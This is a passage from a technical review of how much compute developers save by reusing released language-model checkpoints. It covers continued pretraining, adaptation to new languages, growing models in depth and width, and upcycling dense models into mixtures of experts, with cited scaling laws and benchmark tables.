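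The last row may also be too optimistic. The formula fits only while the new data are less than about a tenth of what a model of that size needs to get within 1% of its best loss. Past that point, pretraining hurt the smallest models. A model with a million parameters trained on more than 100 million characters of Python did better starting from random weights than from pretrained ones, and further fine-tuning did not close the gap. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification. They had done little tuning for this case and did not test whether better settings would remove the problem.

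A release is worth more when its training data resemble the new data. When half the pretraining text was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. With these values, the release of the billion-parameter model is worth 3.5 times as much Python in the first row of the table, but only 1.6 times as much in the last.

### What an unfinished checkpoint is worth for adaptation

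Hernandez and colleagues did not vary how long their base models had trained. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did, by fine-tuning 15 checkpoints from the training of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on five small datasets. He fitted

L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is again the loss floor. G is the transfer gap, the part of the loss that only fine-tuning data can reduce, however much the model was pretrained on the original data. The exponents α and β differ from those in the previous formula.

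The gap was the smallest of the five, at 0.17, for mathematics papers that appeared after the pretraining data was compiled, so pretraining seems to transfer easily to newer text of a familiar kind. The gap was 2.57 for an encyclopedia of invented people. Distance between datasets does not explain every value, though. A house cat's genome had a smaller gap (0.55) than a statistics textbook (1.31), which Barnett attributes to the genome having little structure to learn.

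With p measured in training steps, the fitted values can be used to compare the final checkpoint with one from halfway through the run. After fine-tuning with f at 1,000, near the top of the tested range, the halfway checkpoint would have a loss about 1% higher on both the mathematics papers and the encyclopedia. The second half of the pretraining compute therefore adds little for a small adaptation, and publishing an unfinished checkpoint gives later developers most of the benefit. This evidence comes from one model and tiny datasets, so it does not carry over to developers who train on billions of new tokens.

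### Moving to another language

In 2024 experiments, researchers trained English models of up to 5.5 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, then continued training each on Chinese. They also trained models of the same sizes on Chinese from scratch. The models that started from English checkpoints needed 25% to 50% fewer Chinese tokens to reach a given loss. The largest needed 70 billion tokens to reach a loss that took 110 billion from scratch.

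Starting from the English base model reduced the new training needed from 110 billion tokens, the amount used from scratch, to 70 billion. The 40 billion tokens saved equal about 36% of the 110 billion used to train the base. Counting both stages, the warm-started model used 180 billion tokens, so this approach saves compute only when someone else has already trained the English model.

The percentage saved fell during each run, but the fitted curves of loss against compute for the two kinds of training were almost parallel, which suggests that the advantage lasts at any scale. The design of the experiments probably explains the discrepancy. Each larger Chinese run started from a larger English model that had received more training, so the compute already spent on the starting model grew along with the budget. A developer with a growing budget and one fixed release would see the percentage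 saved shrink.

Here too, a checkpoint helps more when its training language is similar to the new one. French gained more than Russian or Chinese from the same English checkpoint. Starting from a multilingual model can help even more. *Efficient Language Model Training through Cross-Lingual and Progressive Transfer Learning* (2023) reports that German models needed 50% of the tokens required to train from scratch when they started from GPT-2, an English model, and 20% when they started from the multilingual BLOOM. This method also used embeddings from a small German model, so not all of the saving came from the large released model.

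Where text in the target language is scarce, a model trained from scratch may never match one that continues from a released model. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that a model pretrained mostly on English and then trained further on Portuguese beat a model of the same architecture trained from scratch on twice as many Portuguese tokens. In *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024), the Swallow models, which are Meta's Llama 2 models trained on about 100 billion more tokens, scored 8.4 to 17.4 points above Japanese models trained from scratch. Other teams trained those from-scratch models on other data, so only part of that lead comes from starting with Llama 2. The first 20 billion added tokens brought the largest improvement.

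With enough compute and data, pretraining from scratch can still outperform fine-tuning an existing checkpoint. *ATLAS* (2025), a study of 774 multilingual training runs with models of up to eight billion parameters, identifies the crossover points for multilingual checkpoints.

### Why German failed and Arabic worked

Dobler and de Melo show that continued pretraining on a language can make a model worse at that language. They trained Mistral-7B on 8 billion tokens of German, using about 3.4e20 FLOP. Its average on six German benchmarks fell from 51.2 to between 46.1 and 47.2, depending on the tokenizer and the numerical precision. A second recipe with cleaner data reached 49.1, still below the original model. LeoLM, a separate project that used 64 billion tokens and eight times the compute, reached 51.8, which is 0.6 points above the original model. The second recipe, applied to Arabic,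 raised the average on Arabic benchmarks from 47.4 to 53.6.

They explain that Mistral-7B had already trained on plenty of German and had little left to gain, whereas Arabic was poorly represented. Forgetting probably accounts for the rest. They trained on German alone, with no replay and at twice the learning rate of the LeoLM recipe, and the average on English benchmarks dropped from 62.4 to about 47 in the best case. Four of the six German benchmarks are translations of English ones, so losing general knowledge would lower those scores too.

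Loss per German word, however, fell from 2.56 to about 1.6 during training, so the model became much better at predicting German web text while it became worse at answering questions in German. A compute estimate based on this loss would show a large saving from starting with Mistral-7B, even though the extra compute was wasted if judged by the benchmarks. Estimates based only on loss, including the 25% to 50% for Chinese, may therefore overstate or understate how much useful ability a developer gains.

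### Improving a model across the board

Parmar and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted a better general model rather than one for a new language. They started with a 15-billion-parameter model that had trained on 8 trillion tokens and averaged 48.9 across four benchmarks: MMLU, common-sense completions, Python programming, and school mathematics in three languages.

The paper's main result is a 9% gain in average accuracy over the same checkpoint trained on 300 billion more tokens of the original pretraining mixture. That baseline scored 51.5, and the paper's recipe, with the same number of extra tokens, scored 56.1, which is 4.6 points higher. The gain over the untouched checkpoint is 15%. Neither percentage measures the compute that reuse saves, because neither compares the result with a model trained from scratch. The 9% measures how much the choice of data and learning rate improved the continued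 training.

The recipe starts with a data mixture close to the original but gives more weight to high-quality sources. Once the learning rate has fallen to a fifth of its starting value, the recipe switches to a second mixture, which adds 2.8 billion tokens of questions and answers and favours the subjects where the model is weak. Much of the gain came from the questions and answers. Just adding them for the last 50 billion tokens raised the score from 51.5 to 54.3. A from-scratch run could also finish with this data, so a fair comparison would give it the same improvement.

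Training on the 300 billion tokens took 3.75% as much compute as training the base model. Training on 100 billion, or 1.25%, gave a score of 55.0, and training on a trillion, or 12.5%, gave 56.8. The shortest of these runs gave more than three quarters of the gain from the longest. Parmar and colleagues suspect that gains slowed because the model saw the same documents repeatedly. They also found that restarting the optimiser from zero made a negligible difference, as Ibrahim and colleagues had found with a smaller and much less heavily trained model.

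### Recent adaptations and their compute

Corrêa and colleagues give the clearest account of compute in their Portuguese adaptation, because they estimate FLOP for both the base model and the continued training. They group their tests into an easier set, covering fluency and common sense, and a harder set of exams, knowledge questions and reading comprehension.

| Base model | Additional compute (FLOP) | Relative to base | Easier tests | Harder tests |
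|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5e20 | 0.12% | 26.4 → 39.9 | 32.4 → 30.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.0e20 | 0.25% | 40.9 → 48.0 | 48.0 → 47.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.1e21 | 0.13% | 52.5 → 57.4 | 63.2 → 61.0 |

A model of about 0.6 billion parameters was also trained from scratch on 408 billion tokens, which took roughly ten times the compute used to adapt the smallest adapted model. It scored 40.3 on the easier tests, level with that adapted model, but only 1.0 on the harder ones, which is close to guessing. A modest amount of compute is therefore enough to train a model from scratch to write fluent Portuguese. The release supplies the knowledge and reasoning behind the exam answers, though all three adapted models lost a little of that.

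Corrêa and colleagues estimate that a three-billion-parameter model needs at least 660 billion tokens just for its scores on the harder tests to begin rising. That is about 1.2e22 FLOP, roughly ten times the additional compute of their largest adaptation. A developer training from scratch who wants Portuguese together with Qwen3's general ability would have to reproduce most of Qwen3's training. Adapting Qwen3 should therefore recover close to the maximum share of sunk compute, although the resulting model is about as capable as the release.

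Mathematics improves with similarly little compute. *PRISM* (2026) describes training Granite-4 Micro, an open three-billion-parameter model from IBM, on a mixture of mathematics and code. After 10.5 billion tokens, about 1.9e20 FLOP, its average mathematics score had risen from 26.3 to 40.2. Tripling the tokens added only 2.2 points. Corrêa and colleagues count 12 trillion training tokens for Granite-3.3-2B, an earlier IBM model of similar size. If Granite-4 Micro was pretrained on as many, the first 10.5 billion tokens were about 0.09% of its pretraining. Code scores rose from 1.3 to 9.6, then fell to 7.6 with further training. Scores on two general collections of benchmarks stayed 2 to 3 points below the original model's at every token budget, so some forgetting happened early in the training.

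The choice of data can determine whether such a short run works. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared four data mixtures for Steerling-8B, a model designed to be easier to interpret, in runs of 10 billion tokens. Every mixture except code alone brought a substantial improvement, but only one, which added code to other material, improved every benchmark. The developers then trained the model on that mixture for 150 billion tokens, or about 7e21 FLOP.

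Software agents, which work through a programming task in many steps, seem to need more new data. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports on N-3.5 Lightning, a model trained on up to 500 billion further tokens, including software-engineering data, before its developers fine-tuned it. For a base model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, that would be 5% extra compute. The developers also fine-tuned the original model in the same way and compared the two on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in software projects. The first-attempt success rate of the longer-trained model was 3.8 percentage points higher on the standard version and 7.0 points higher on the multilingual version, which covers several programming languages. Most of the gain on the standard version came within the first 100 billion tokens, but the multilingual score was still rising at 500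 billion.

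## Growing a released model into a larger one

Continued pretraining does not change a model's size, and a small model improves slowly once it has been trained on a lot of text. A developer who wants a stronger general model can add layers, width or experts to the released one and then train the enlarged version. Researchers call this model growth.

### Adding width, layers and experts

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens introduced the basic operation in *Net2Net* (2015), for convolutional image classifiers. To widen a layer, they copied neurons along with their incoming weights, so each copy produces the same activation as the original. They then halved the outgoing weights of both neurons to keep the next layer's input unchanged. If the activation is a and the original outgoing weight is v, the next layer receives ½va + ½va = va. The enlarged network computes exactly the same function as the small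 one, a property known as function preservation.

Zero-padding is a simpler way to widen a model. The developer places each trained weight matrix in the corner of a larger matrix and fills the rest with zeros. The new neurons output zero, so the enlarged network behaves like the original. In a transformer the match is only approximate, because the layers that rescale activations depend on the width.

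A transformer can be deepened by repeating its layers because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives from the layer below. Running a layer twice therefore makes a similar small correction twice, without greatly changing the vector. Stacking places a copy of the whole model on top of the original, so layers 1, 2, 3 become 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Interposition repeats each layer in place, giving 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Both methods change the model's function, but the damage is usually small. In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) doubled the depth of a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters, and its average benchmark score fell from 40.1 to 39.4 before any further training. The same change lowered the score of a model with an older design, which rescales activations after the addition instead of before it, from 37.4 to 29.1.

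A mixture-of-experts model can also gain experts. Its router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. Wang and colleagues copied every expert along with its router weights, and doubled the number of experts active per token from 4 to 8. Either change alone worked less well. Together they raised total parameters from 3.5 to 6.6 billion, but active parameters only from 0.70 to 0.89 billion. When InfiX AI built the model in *InfiX-V1*, it copied only the most-used experts and separately raised the number active per token. Activating more experts lowered the loss almost at once, with quickly shrinking returns, whereas new experts helped only after long further training.

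### Why copies need noise

Widening a layer with exact copies of its neurons does not let it compute anything new, even after further training. Two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights produce the same activation and receive the same gradient, so the optimiser changes them in the same way and they stay identical to each other.

Zero-padding has a related problem. The gradient for a neuron's outgoing weights is proportional to its activation, and the gradient for its incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights. A neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights both start at zero therefore receives no gradient, and its weights stay at zero.

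A little random noise fixes both problems. Mallik and colleagues used zero-padding to grow a model from 32 to 286 million parameters. Without noise its final loss was 2.76, and with any of the noise levels they tried it was 2.50 or lower. When Wang and colleagues copied experts, they added noise with a standard deviation of 1% of that of the original weights. Compared with exact copies, the training loss was about the same, but the average benchmark score was about one point higher. Noise of 10% gave about half that improvement. Experts that started from random weights did much worse than either kind of copy, so most of the benefit comes from what the copies inherit. (Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts takes far more noise, above 50%, because the router there starts from random weights.)

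A layer and its copy sit at different depths, so they receive different inputs and gradients, and their weights diverge without added noise.

Preserving a model's function when enlarging it can make later training less effective. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (Bu, 2025) compared ways of initialising new layers. Layers set to zero left the loss unchanged when they were added but could hardly learn afterwards. Copied or randomly initialised layers made the loss jump, but it then fell quickly. Mallik and colleagues saw the same pattern when widening models. Function-preserving copies gave the enlarged model a good start, but a method that disturbed the weights more ended with a lower loss.

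### Whether stacking or interposition works better

Wang and colleagues argue that interposition suits well-trained models. They measured the average size of the expert weights in each layer of their own models and several public ones. In all of them, the weights were small in the first layers, grew steadily through the middle and shrank slightly near the end. Stacking breaks this pattern because it places a first layer directly above a last one. In their 3-billion-parameter model, the drop there was about ten times the usual difference between neighbouring layers, and part of the new training went into repairing it.

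In their tests, the difference between the methods appeared as the profile formed. When they grew the model very early, interposition and stacking did about equally well. Interposition began to do better once the model had received roughly the compute that the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule recommends, about 5.9e19 FLOP counting active parameters. When they grew a checkpoint trained with seven times that compute, the interposed model scored 45.7 after 16,000 further steps and the stacked one scored 42.2. Scores vary by a point or more between measurements, but interposition was about two points ahead on average over the last six.

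Other groups have not found this advantage. Bu compared the two orderings on a six-layer language model and an image classifier and found little difference. InfiX AI also saw no clear gain from interposition and chose stacking, partly because its model alternates two kinds of attention layer in a fixed pattern that interposition would break. It also removes some layers on each side of the seam, which may avoid the worst of the mismatch. Interposition is probably still the better default for an ordinary release, because Wang and colleagues found it ahead for models trained far past the recommended compute, as published open models tend to be. The choice affects how fast the enlarged model recovers but is unlikely to decide whether growth is worthwhile.

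### Growth when the small model's compute counts

Growing a model can use compute more efficiently than training at full size, even if the developer has to train the small model too. This is because the best model size increases with the compute used so far. With 1e21 FLOP, the refitted scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues predicts a loss of 2.31 for a model of 2.9 billion parameters and 2.36 for one of 10 billion. The larger model reaches a lower loss only with more compute. A run that starts small and grows stays closer to the best size throughout.

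In an early large test, described in its 2021 report on Gopher, DeepMind grew a model from 4.5 to 9 billion parameters and used 40% less compute than training the larger model from scratch. Growing a model from 3 to 7.1 billion parameters did not work. The method seemed sensitive to fairly small changes in the growth factor, which was 2 in the first case and about 2.4 in the second.

Shen, Walsh and colleagues (2022) made the procedure more systematic in *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models*. Their growth operations transform the whole training state, including the optimiser's running averages and the learning-rate schedule. The operations are designed to keep the loss unchanged when the model is enlarged, and to let it then improve as fast as a model of that size trained from scratch to the same loss. Staged training saved up to 22% of the compute. Someone who downloads only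 the weights cannot reproduce the method exactly, because the optimiser state is missing.

The 20% saving reported in *InfiX-V1*, four years after staged training, comes from a fitted growth law. InfiX AI trained a series of mixture-of-experts models at full size. For comparison, it trained shallower models and deepened each once, at the same point in training, to the same final size. Both groups used the same data and schedule. With C as total compute, including any used before growth, in petaFLOP/s-days (one is 8.64e19 FLOP), the best losses at each budget fit

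L = 2.426 × C^−0.0597 for training from scratch

L = 2.394 × C^−0.0597 for depth growth

At equal compute the grown models have a loss only 1.3% lower. To find the saving, set the two losses equal and solve for the ratio of compute:

C_grown / C_scratch = (2.394 / 2.426)^(1/0.0597) = 0.9868^16.75 ≈ 0.80

That ratio is the 20% saving, and it is sensitive to error. If the true gap in loss were 1.0% instead of 1.3%, the saving would be about 15%. The fit also uses the same exponent for both curves. This assumes that the percentage saved is the same at every budget, so the fit can't be used to test that.

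InfiX AI grew InfiX-V1 four times during pretraining, first by activating more experts, then by adding layers, then by adding experts, and finally by activating more experts again. The loss jumped when layers were added but fell below its earlier level within 100 steps. It recovered much more slowly after experts were added. In a smaller model with 3 billion active parameters, adding depth raised the average benchmark score by 4.8 points at equal compute, compared with 0.7 points for a modest increase in experts. The final model was trained on 13.4 trillion tokens, which would take about 1.2e24 FLOP at full size, so growth works in industrial training. InfiX AI also reports about eight times as much capability per unit of compute as the next best open model, but that figure reflects differences in data, architecture and training as well as growth, and no InfiX-V1 was trained from scratch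 for comparison.

### An 80% saving from almost nothing

Bu reports a far larger saving. Training starts with a model that has either one transformer layer or none, only the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. After 80% of the run, Bu adds the remaining layers with random weights and trains the full model for the last 20%. In the largest test, a model of 0.15 billion parameters grew to 60 layers and 7 billion parameters, and its validation loss was within 0.2% of that of a model trained at full size throughout. The run takes 0.8 × 0.15/7 + 0.2, or about 22%, of the full-size compute.

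The enlarged model benefited from the small one's training. When Bu trained a full-size model from scratch for only the last 20% of the iterations, with the schedule shortened to match, it ended with a clearly higher loss than the enlarged model. But the full-size baseline was also wasteful. Bu's runs lasted about 600,000 iterations, or some 320 billion tokens at the batch size Bu's figures imply. The training set, OpenWebText, has only about 9 billion tokens, so the models saw the same text around 35 times. Most of the full-size compute could probably be cut with little effect on the loss. *InfiX-V1* compares models on much more varied text, and only at the best loss for each budget, which probably explains much of why it finds a 20% saving and Bu finds 80%.

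Most of the 80% saving comes from the recipe. Training the layerless model took less than 2% of the full-size compute, and anyone could repeat it, so a developer who downloaded that model would save at most this 2%.

Bu also found that the small model's depth hardly mattered. Enlarging a six-layer model 60% of the way through a run gave about the same result as enlarging a one-layer model at that point, although the six-layer model had taken much more compute. If this held generally, a later developer would gain little from a release that had more layers and had taken more compute to train. Wang and colleagues tested a version of that claim by varying how long the small model had trained.

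### Twelve checkpoints of one model

Wang and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter model for about 96,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 8,000 steps, 12 in all. They doubled the depth of each checkpoint by interposition, making a 6-billion-parameter model with 1.0 billion active parameters, and trained each of these larger models with about 3e20 FLOP of additional compute. They also trained a model of the larger size from random weights with the same amount of compute. Their reported score averages MMLU with a group of six multiple-choice tests.

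In a second comparison, total compute was equal at about 1.2e21 FLOP, so a model grown from a later checkpoint got less new training. The table gives the scores from both comparisons and the sunk compute, calculated from the active parameters and batch size. For equal total compute, each score is the average of the last six measurements, or the last four for the checkpoint at 64,000 steps.

| Checkpoint (steps) | Sunk compute (FLOP) | Score after equal additional compute | Score at equal total compute |
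|---|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | 0 | 38.8 | 45.8 |
| 8,000 | 1.4e20 | 42.1 | 47.0 |
| 16,000 | 2.8e20 | 44.7 | 47.4 |
| 24,000 | 4.2e20 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| 40,000 | 7.1e20 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| 56,000 | 9.9e20 | 47.4 | 45.7 |
| 64,000 | 1.1e21 | 47.8 | 45.4 |
| 72,000 | 1.3e21 | 47.9 | not tested |
| 88,000 | 1.6e21 | 49.0 | not tested |
| 96,000 | 1.7e21 | 48.5 | not tested |

At equal additional compute, every checkpoint beats training from scratch, by 3 points for the earliest and 10 for the best late one. Later checkpoints generally do better, but the returns fall sharply. Moving from the 8,000-step checkpoint to the 40,000-step one adds 4.9 points, while the next 32,000 steps, which took the same compute, add 0.9.

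After 72,000 steps the original run began to lower its learning rate. This annealing raised the small model's score from 44.9 to 48.1, but the score after growth rose only from 47.9 to 48.5. Wang and colleagues continued training every enlarged model at the same high learning rate, which they suspect does not suit annealed checkpoints. They recommend growing from a checkpoint in the constant phase or tuning the learning rate carefully. Their explanation fits what happens when models resume training at their original size, where raising the learning rate again undoes much of the gain from the decay.

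These late results should also be compared with the score of the original 3-billion-parameter model, which was 48.1 at the end of its run. Doubling its depth and training it with a further 3e20 FLOP raised the score to 48.5, so the small model already had almost all of the enlarged model's ten-point lead over the model trained from scratch.

At equal total compute, models grown from checkpoints at 8,000 to 40,000 steps finish one to one and a half points ahead of the model trained at full size. The lead disappears for models grown from the 56,000-step checkpoint. The averages for the last two checkpoints include measurements from soon after growth, when the models had not yet recovered, and by the final measurement even these models had caught up with the full-size one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the additional compute should be at least of the same order of magnitude as the compute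 already used to train the checkpoint. With less, the enlarged model does not have time to use its new layers.

In a larger test, they then trained a 17-billion-parameter model with 2.2 billion active parameters on about 600 billion tokens, using roughly 7e21 FLOP. They doubled its depth and trained it further, then doubled its experts and trained it again. The average score rose from 58.6 for the original to 61.9 for the 35-billion-parameter version and 64.2 for the final 70-billion-parameter version.

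The paper reports a 10.6% higher score than training from scratch with the same additional compute. The baseline seems to be the 17-billion-parameter model, since its score of 58.0 lies on that model's training curve and the full results include no 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. At equal total compute, the enlarged model beat the small one by 3.0 points. The experiment shows that enlarging a model lets it keep improving after its progress has slowed. It doesn't show how much compute a developer saves in reaching 70 billion parameters, because no model of that size was trained from scratch.

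### Growing a model from its weights alone

Mallik and colleagues designed their study for developers who have only the weights of a release. Their method extends the shrink-and-perturb remedy for image classifiers and has three steps, which they call shrink-zero-perturb:

θ_new = λ × G(θ_old) + noise

G pads the old weights with zeros to the new size, λ is 0.4, and the noise has a standard deviation of one over the square root of the new width. The new neurons' signal comes only from noise at first, so it is small compared with the signal from the trained weights. Multiplying the trained weights by 0.4 makes the new neurons' signal about 2.5 times larger relative to theirs. λ values of 0.2 and 0.4 both worked.

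They trained dense models of 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10, 20 or 30 tokens per parameter. Shrink-zero-perturb reached a lower loss than Net2Net at every size they compared. It also beat HyperCloning, a newer function-preserving method, but the gap was small by the end of training. When they grew a model from 77 to 287 million parameters, shrink-zero-perturb reached a loss of 1.67 and HyperCloning reached 1.69.

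Mallik and colleagues found an upper bound on the growth factor, beyond which training from scratch does as well. For a target of 135 million parameters, the bound for shrink-zero-perturb fell from about 6.9 early in training to 4.5 at the end. For Net2Net, which copies neurons, it fell from 4.9 to 1, so the method eventually gave no advantage. A small release makes up only a small part of a much larger model, and heavily enlarged models increasingly resembled models trained from scratch. The paper recommends a growth factor of 2 when a developer can do only one run. The narrow range agrees with Gopher, where doubling worked and a factor of 2.4 did not, though the two studies used very different methods and model sizes.

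They also fitted scaling laws to the runs with a growth factor of about 2. The advantage of the warm start generally shrinks as the number of tokens per parameter rises, so they advise growing a model when it will be trained on 20 tokens per parameter or fewer. For a model with 287 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the fits predict a loss of 1.69 after growth and 1.72 from scratch. According to the from-scratch fit, a model trained from scratch would need about 1.75 times as many tokens to reach 1.69.

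With a half-size base model trained at the same ratio, growth would use 1.25 times the target's own budget in total and reach the same loss as a from-scratch run that used 1.75 times that budget. Growth would still be ahead if the gap in loss were half as large. The difference between two fitted curves is sensitive to errors in either fit, but the direction of this result agrees with the other studies.

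The direct test seemed to show otherwise, since the advantage vanished at the two largest budgets once Mallik and colleagues counted the base model's compute. The learning-rate schedule may explain some of that. The full run for this target takes 9.9e18 FLOP, and the learning rate starts to fall after 80% of it, at about 7.9e18. The advantage disappeared between 7.5e18 and 8.7e18 FLOP, and by 8.7e18 the model trained from scratch was already benefiting from the decay. If they shifted each grown model's curve by the compute of its base, the grown models were still at the high learning rate, or had only just left it, so their loss looked worse than it would have in a run planned to end there. A fair test would plan each grown run to finish within the budget left after subtracting the base model's compute, as a developer would.

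A learning rate that suits the small model may not suit the larger one. Mallik and colleagues tested this in small regression networks, running hundreds of configurations at each size. Reusing the small network's settings worked worse as the growth factor rose, but adjusting them with μP, a standard set of width-based rules, came close to the best setting in the search. A developer who uses these rules can avoid many tuning runs.

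### What limits the evidence

Mallik and colleagues changed only the width. Adding depth seems more productive, at least in mixtures of experts, as both Wang and colleagues and InfiX AI found. A bound measured on width alone may therefore be too strict for developers who add layers, with or without adding width. The largest models Mallik and colleagues trained were also too weak for benchmark scores to be very informative. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, the grown model with 1.2 billion parameters scored 26.4% and the one trained from scratch scored 26.0%.

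The experiments that compare a grown model with one of the same size trained from scratch are all small by current standards. The 12-checkpoint experiment took about 1.2e21 FLOP per run, roughly a thousandth of what the Allen Institute used for its 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The researchers also grew checkpoints they had trained themselves, usually on the same data they used after enlarging them. A developer who enlarges somebody else's model will use different data and may have to change the tokenizer, and so will lose some of the benefit, for the same reasons as in continued pretraining.

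### How much of the sunk compute growth recovers

For a range of checkpoints, growing the released model saves more compute than was spent training it, compared with training the larger model from scratch. Models that Wang and colleagues grew from checkpoints trained with up to 7.1e20 FLOP finished ahead of the full-size model, and the growth law in *InfiX-V1* implies the same for a single, well-timed depth increase. But a developer without the release could also train a small model and grow it. Compared with that stricter baseline, the release normally can't save more compute than was spent training it.

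The experiment with 12 checkpoints allows a rough estimate on this stricter basis. At equal total compute, models grown from checkpoints at 8,000 to 40,000 steps scored within half a point of each other. A developer who starts from any of these checkpoints therefore gets about the same result as one who used the same total compute on an efficient growth run, so the share recovered is close to 1. The checkpoint at 40,000 steps had already been trained with about 12 times the compute that the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule recommends for the small model.

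The final checkpoint, at 96,000 steps, was trained with 1.7e21 FLOP, 29 times the recommended compute. Its enlarged version scored 48.5 after about 3e20 FLOP more. The model grown from the checkpoint at 16,000 steps needed about 1.2e21 FLOP in total to reach the same score. Releasing the final checkpoint therefore saved roughly 0.9e21 FLOP, or about half the compute used to train it. Scores vary by about a point between neighbouring measurements, so the true share could easily be a third or two thirds. A better learning rate for the annealed checkpoint might also raise the share.

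The practical conditions for growing a model conflict when the release is heavily overtrained. Growing Llama 3 8B to 16 billion parameters stays within the safe factor of 2, but training the result on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 3.1e22 FLOP, one twenty-fourth of the compute used to train the original. Wang and colleagues recommend using an order of magnitude more compute than the original took. Even matching the original's compute would mean training the larger model on about 475 tokens per parameter, where Mallik and colleagues expect a warm start to help little. Growing the model much further would use the compute more efficiently but would exceed the growth factors that have worked reliably.

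Growing a released model thus recovers most of the compute used to train it when that compute was not much more than the model's size warrants, the developer roughly doubles the model's size, and the additional training uses at least as much compute as the original training did. An unfinished checkpoint from the constant phase of training meets the first condition more easily than a finished, overtrained model does. At 20 tokens per parameter, even full recovery saves only a quarter of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch when the model doubles in size, and a sixteenth when it quadruples.

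## Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

Adding layers to a released model raises the compute per token proportionally, while adding experts raises it much less. A developer can add experts to a model that already has some, but many released models are dense, meaning they have none. Converting a dense model into a mixture of experts is called upcycling.

### How upcycling works

A transformer layer has two main parts: attention, which lets each position draw on earlier ones, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately and holds about three quarters of the parameters. Upcycling replaces the feed-forward network in some or all layers:

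1. Copy the embeddings, attention and normalisation weights unchanged.
2. Copy the feed-forward weights into every new expert, often eight of them.
3. Add a router with random weights, often set to pick two experts per token.
4. Continue pretraining, usually with a small extra loss that discourages the router from overusing a few experts.

In *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Liew, Kato and Takase (2025) calculate that a model with eight experts, two of them active for each token, has 6.25 times the parameters of the original dense model but uses only 1.75 times the compute per token.

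The new model starts with a low loss even though its router is random. For a token x, the layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ × fᵢ(x)

where the sum runs over the chosen experts, fᵢ is the function that expert i computes, and the router's weights gᵢ add up to 1. If every expert is a copy of the same f, then y = f(x) whichever experts the router picks, and the model behaves exactly like the dense one.

This property also makes the experts slow to specialise. While their outputs are identical, shifting weight from one to another leaves y unchanged, so the router learns nothing from the prediction loss. The experts eventually drift apart because the router sends them different tokens. But Liew and colleagues suggest, without proof, that if the dense model was well trained, each copy is already close to a good solution for all kinds of text and so changes little in training. *Drop-Upcycling* (Nakamura,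 Akiba and colleagues, 2025) reports a symptom of this problem in one model made by plain upcycling, where the router sent tokens to the same two experts in every layer and left most of the others nearly idle.

### The first results

Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Sparse Upcycling*, using image classifiers and T5, an older kind of language model that uses one network to process the input text and another to generate the output. Raising one image model's accuracy by a percentage point on a test with ten labelled examples per category took an extra 58% of the original training time when the dense model was trained further, and 13% when it was upcycled. Upcycling a T5 model also gave better results than repeating its layers until its running time was similar to the upcycled model's.

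Both comparisons are with other ways of using the same checkpoint. Komatsuzaki and colleagues also trained a T5-style mixture of experts from random weights, and it caught up with the upcycled one after about 120% of the dense model's original training time. They plotted both models against additional training time, so at that point the checkpoint no longer saved anything. *OLMoE* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open mixture of experts, interprets the 120% as a saving of up to the dense model's whole budget, which does not fit that plot.

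The starting conditions were also more favorable than those developers face now. The T5 checkpoints came with public training data and a learning-rate schedule that could be continued. Current open models usually have neither, as a different paper with the same short title, *Sparse Upcycling* (2024), points out.

### A scaling law with an interaction term

Liew and colleagues trained dense models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, upcycled them at different points and fitted a law to the loss:

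L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁) + B × N^(−β) + E

D₁ is the number of tokens used to train the dense model, D₂ is the number used after upcycling, and N is the dense model's parameter count. For eight experts with two active, the fitted constants are A = 16.3, α₁ = 0.043, α₂ = 0.085 and α₃ = 0.0008.

The interaction term, α₃ ln D₁, makes the exponent on D₂ smaller as the dense model receives more training. Raising D₁ from 1 billion to 2 trillion tokens initially multiplies the first term by 0.72, which gives the upcycled model its head start. It also lowers the exponent on D₂ from 0.068 to 0.062, so each doubling of the new training cuts that term by 4.2% instead of 4.6%. A mixture of experts trained from scratch lacks the head start but improves faster, with each doubling cutting the corresponding term by about 11%.

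Liew and colleagues then calculated a threshold D*, the point where an upcycled model that had D* tokens as a dense model and D* more afterwards is only as good as a mixture of experts trained from scratch on D* tokens. Both developers have then used the same additional compute, so the release has saved nothing. With n as the dense model's size in billions of parameters, the threshold is approximately

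D* ≈ 4 × n^(−0.7 + 0.04 ln n) billion tokens

For a dense model with 1 billion parameters, this gives a threshold of 4 billion tokens. For 7 billion parameters, ln n is 1.95, the exponent is −0.62, and the threshold is about 1.2 billion tokens. Real training runs are far longer. Under the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule, these models would train on 20 and 140 billion tokens, respectively. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, about 1,700 times the threshold.

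These unfavorable numbers for upcycling hold only when D₁ equals D₂, which is rarely true of a downloaded model. For a fixed D₁ of 2 trillion tokens, the fitted laws predict that a from-scratch model catches up with an upcycled 7-billion-parameter one after about 0.4 trillion tokens, a fifth of the tokens used to train the dense model. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the curves come within 0.02 of each other but never cross. The law's error on held-out runs was 0.015, so it cannot reliably predict where such close curves meet. These predictions are also extrapolations, because the runs used to fit the law had at most a few hundred billion tokens and no dense model above 1 billion parameters.

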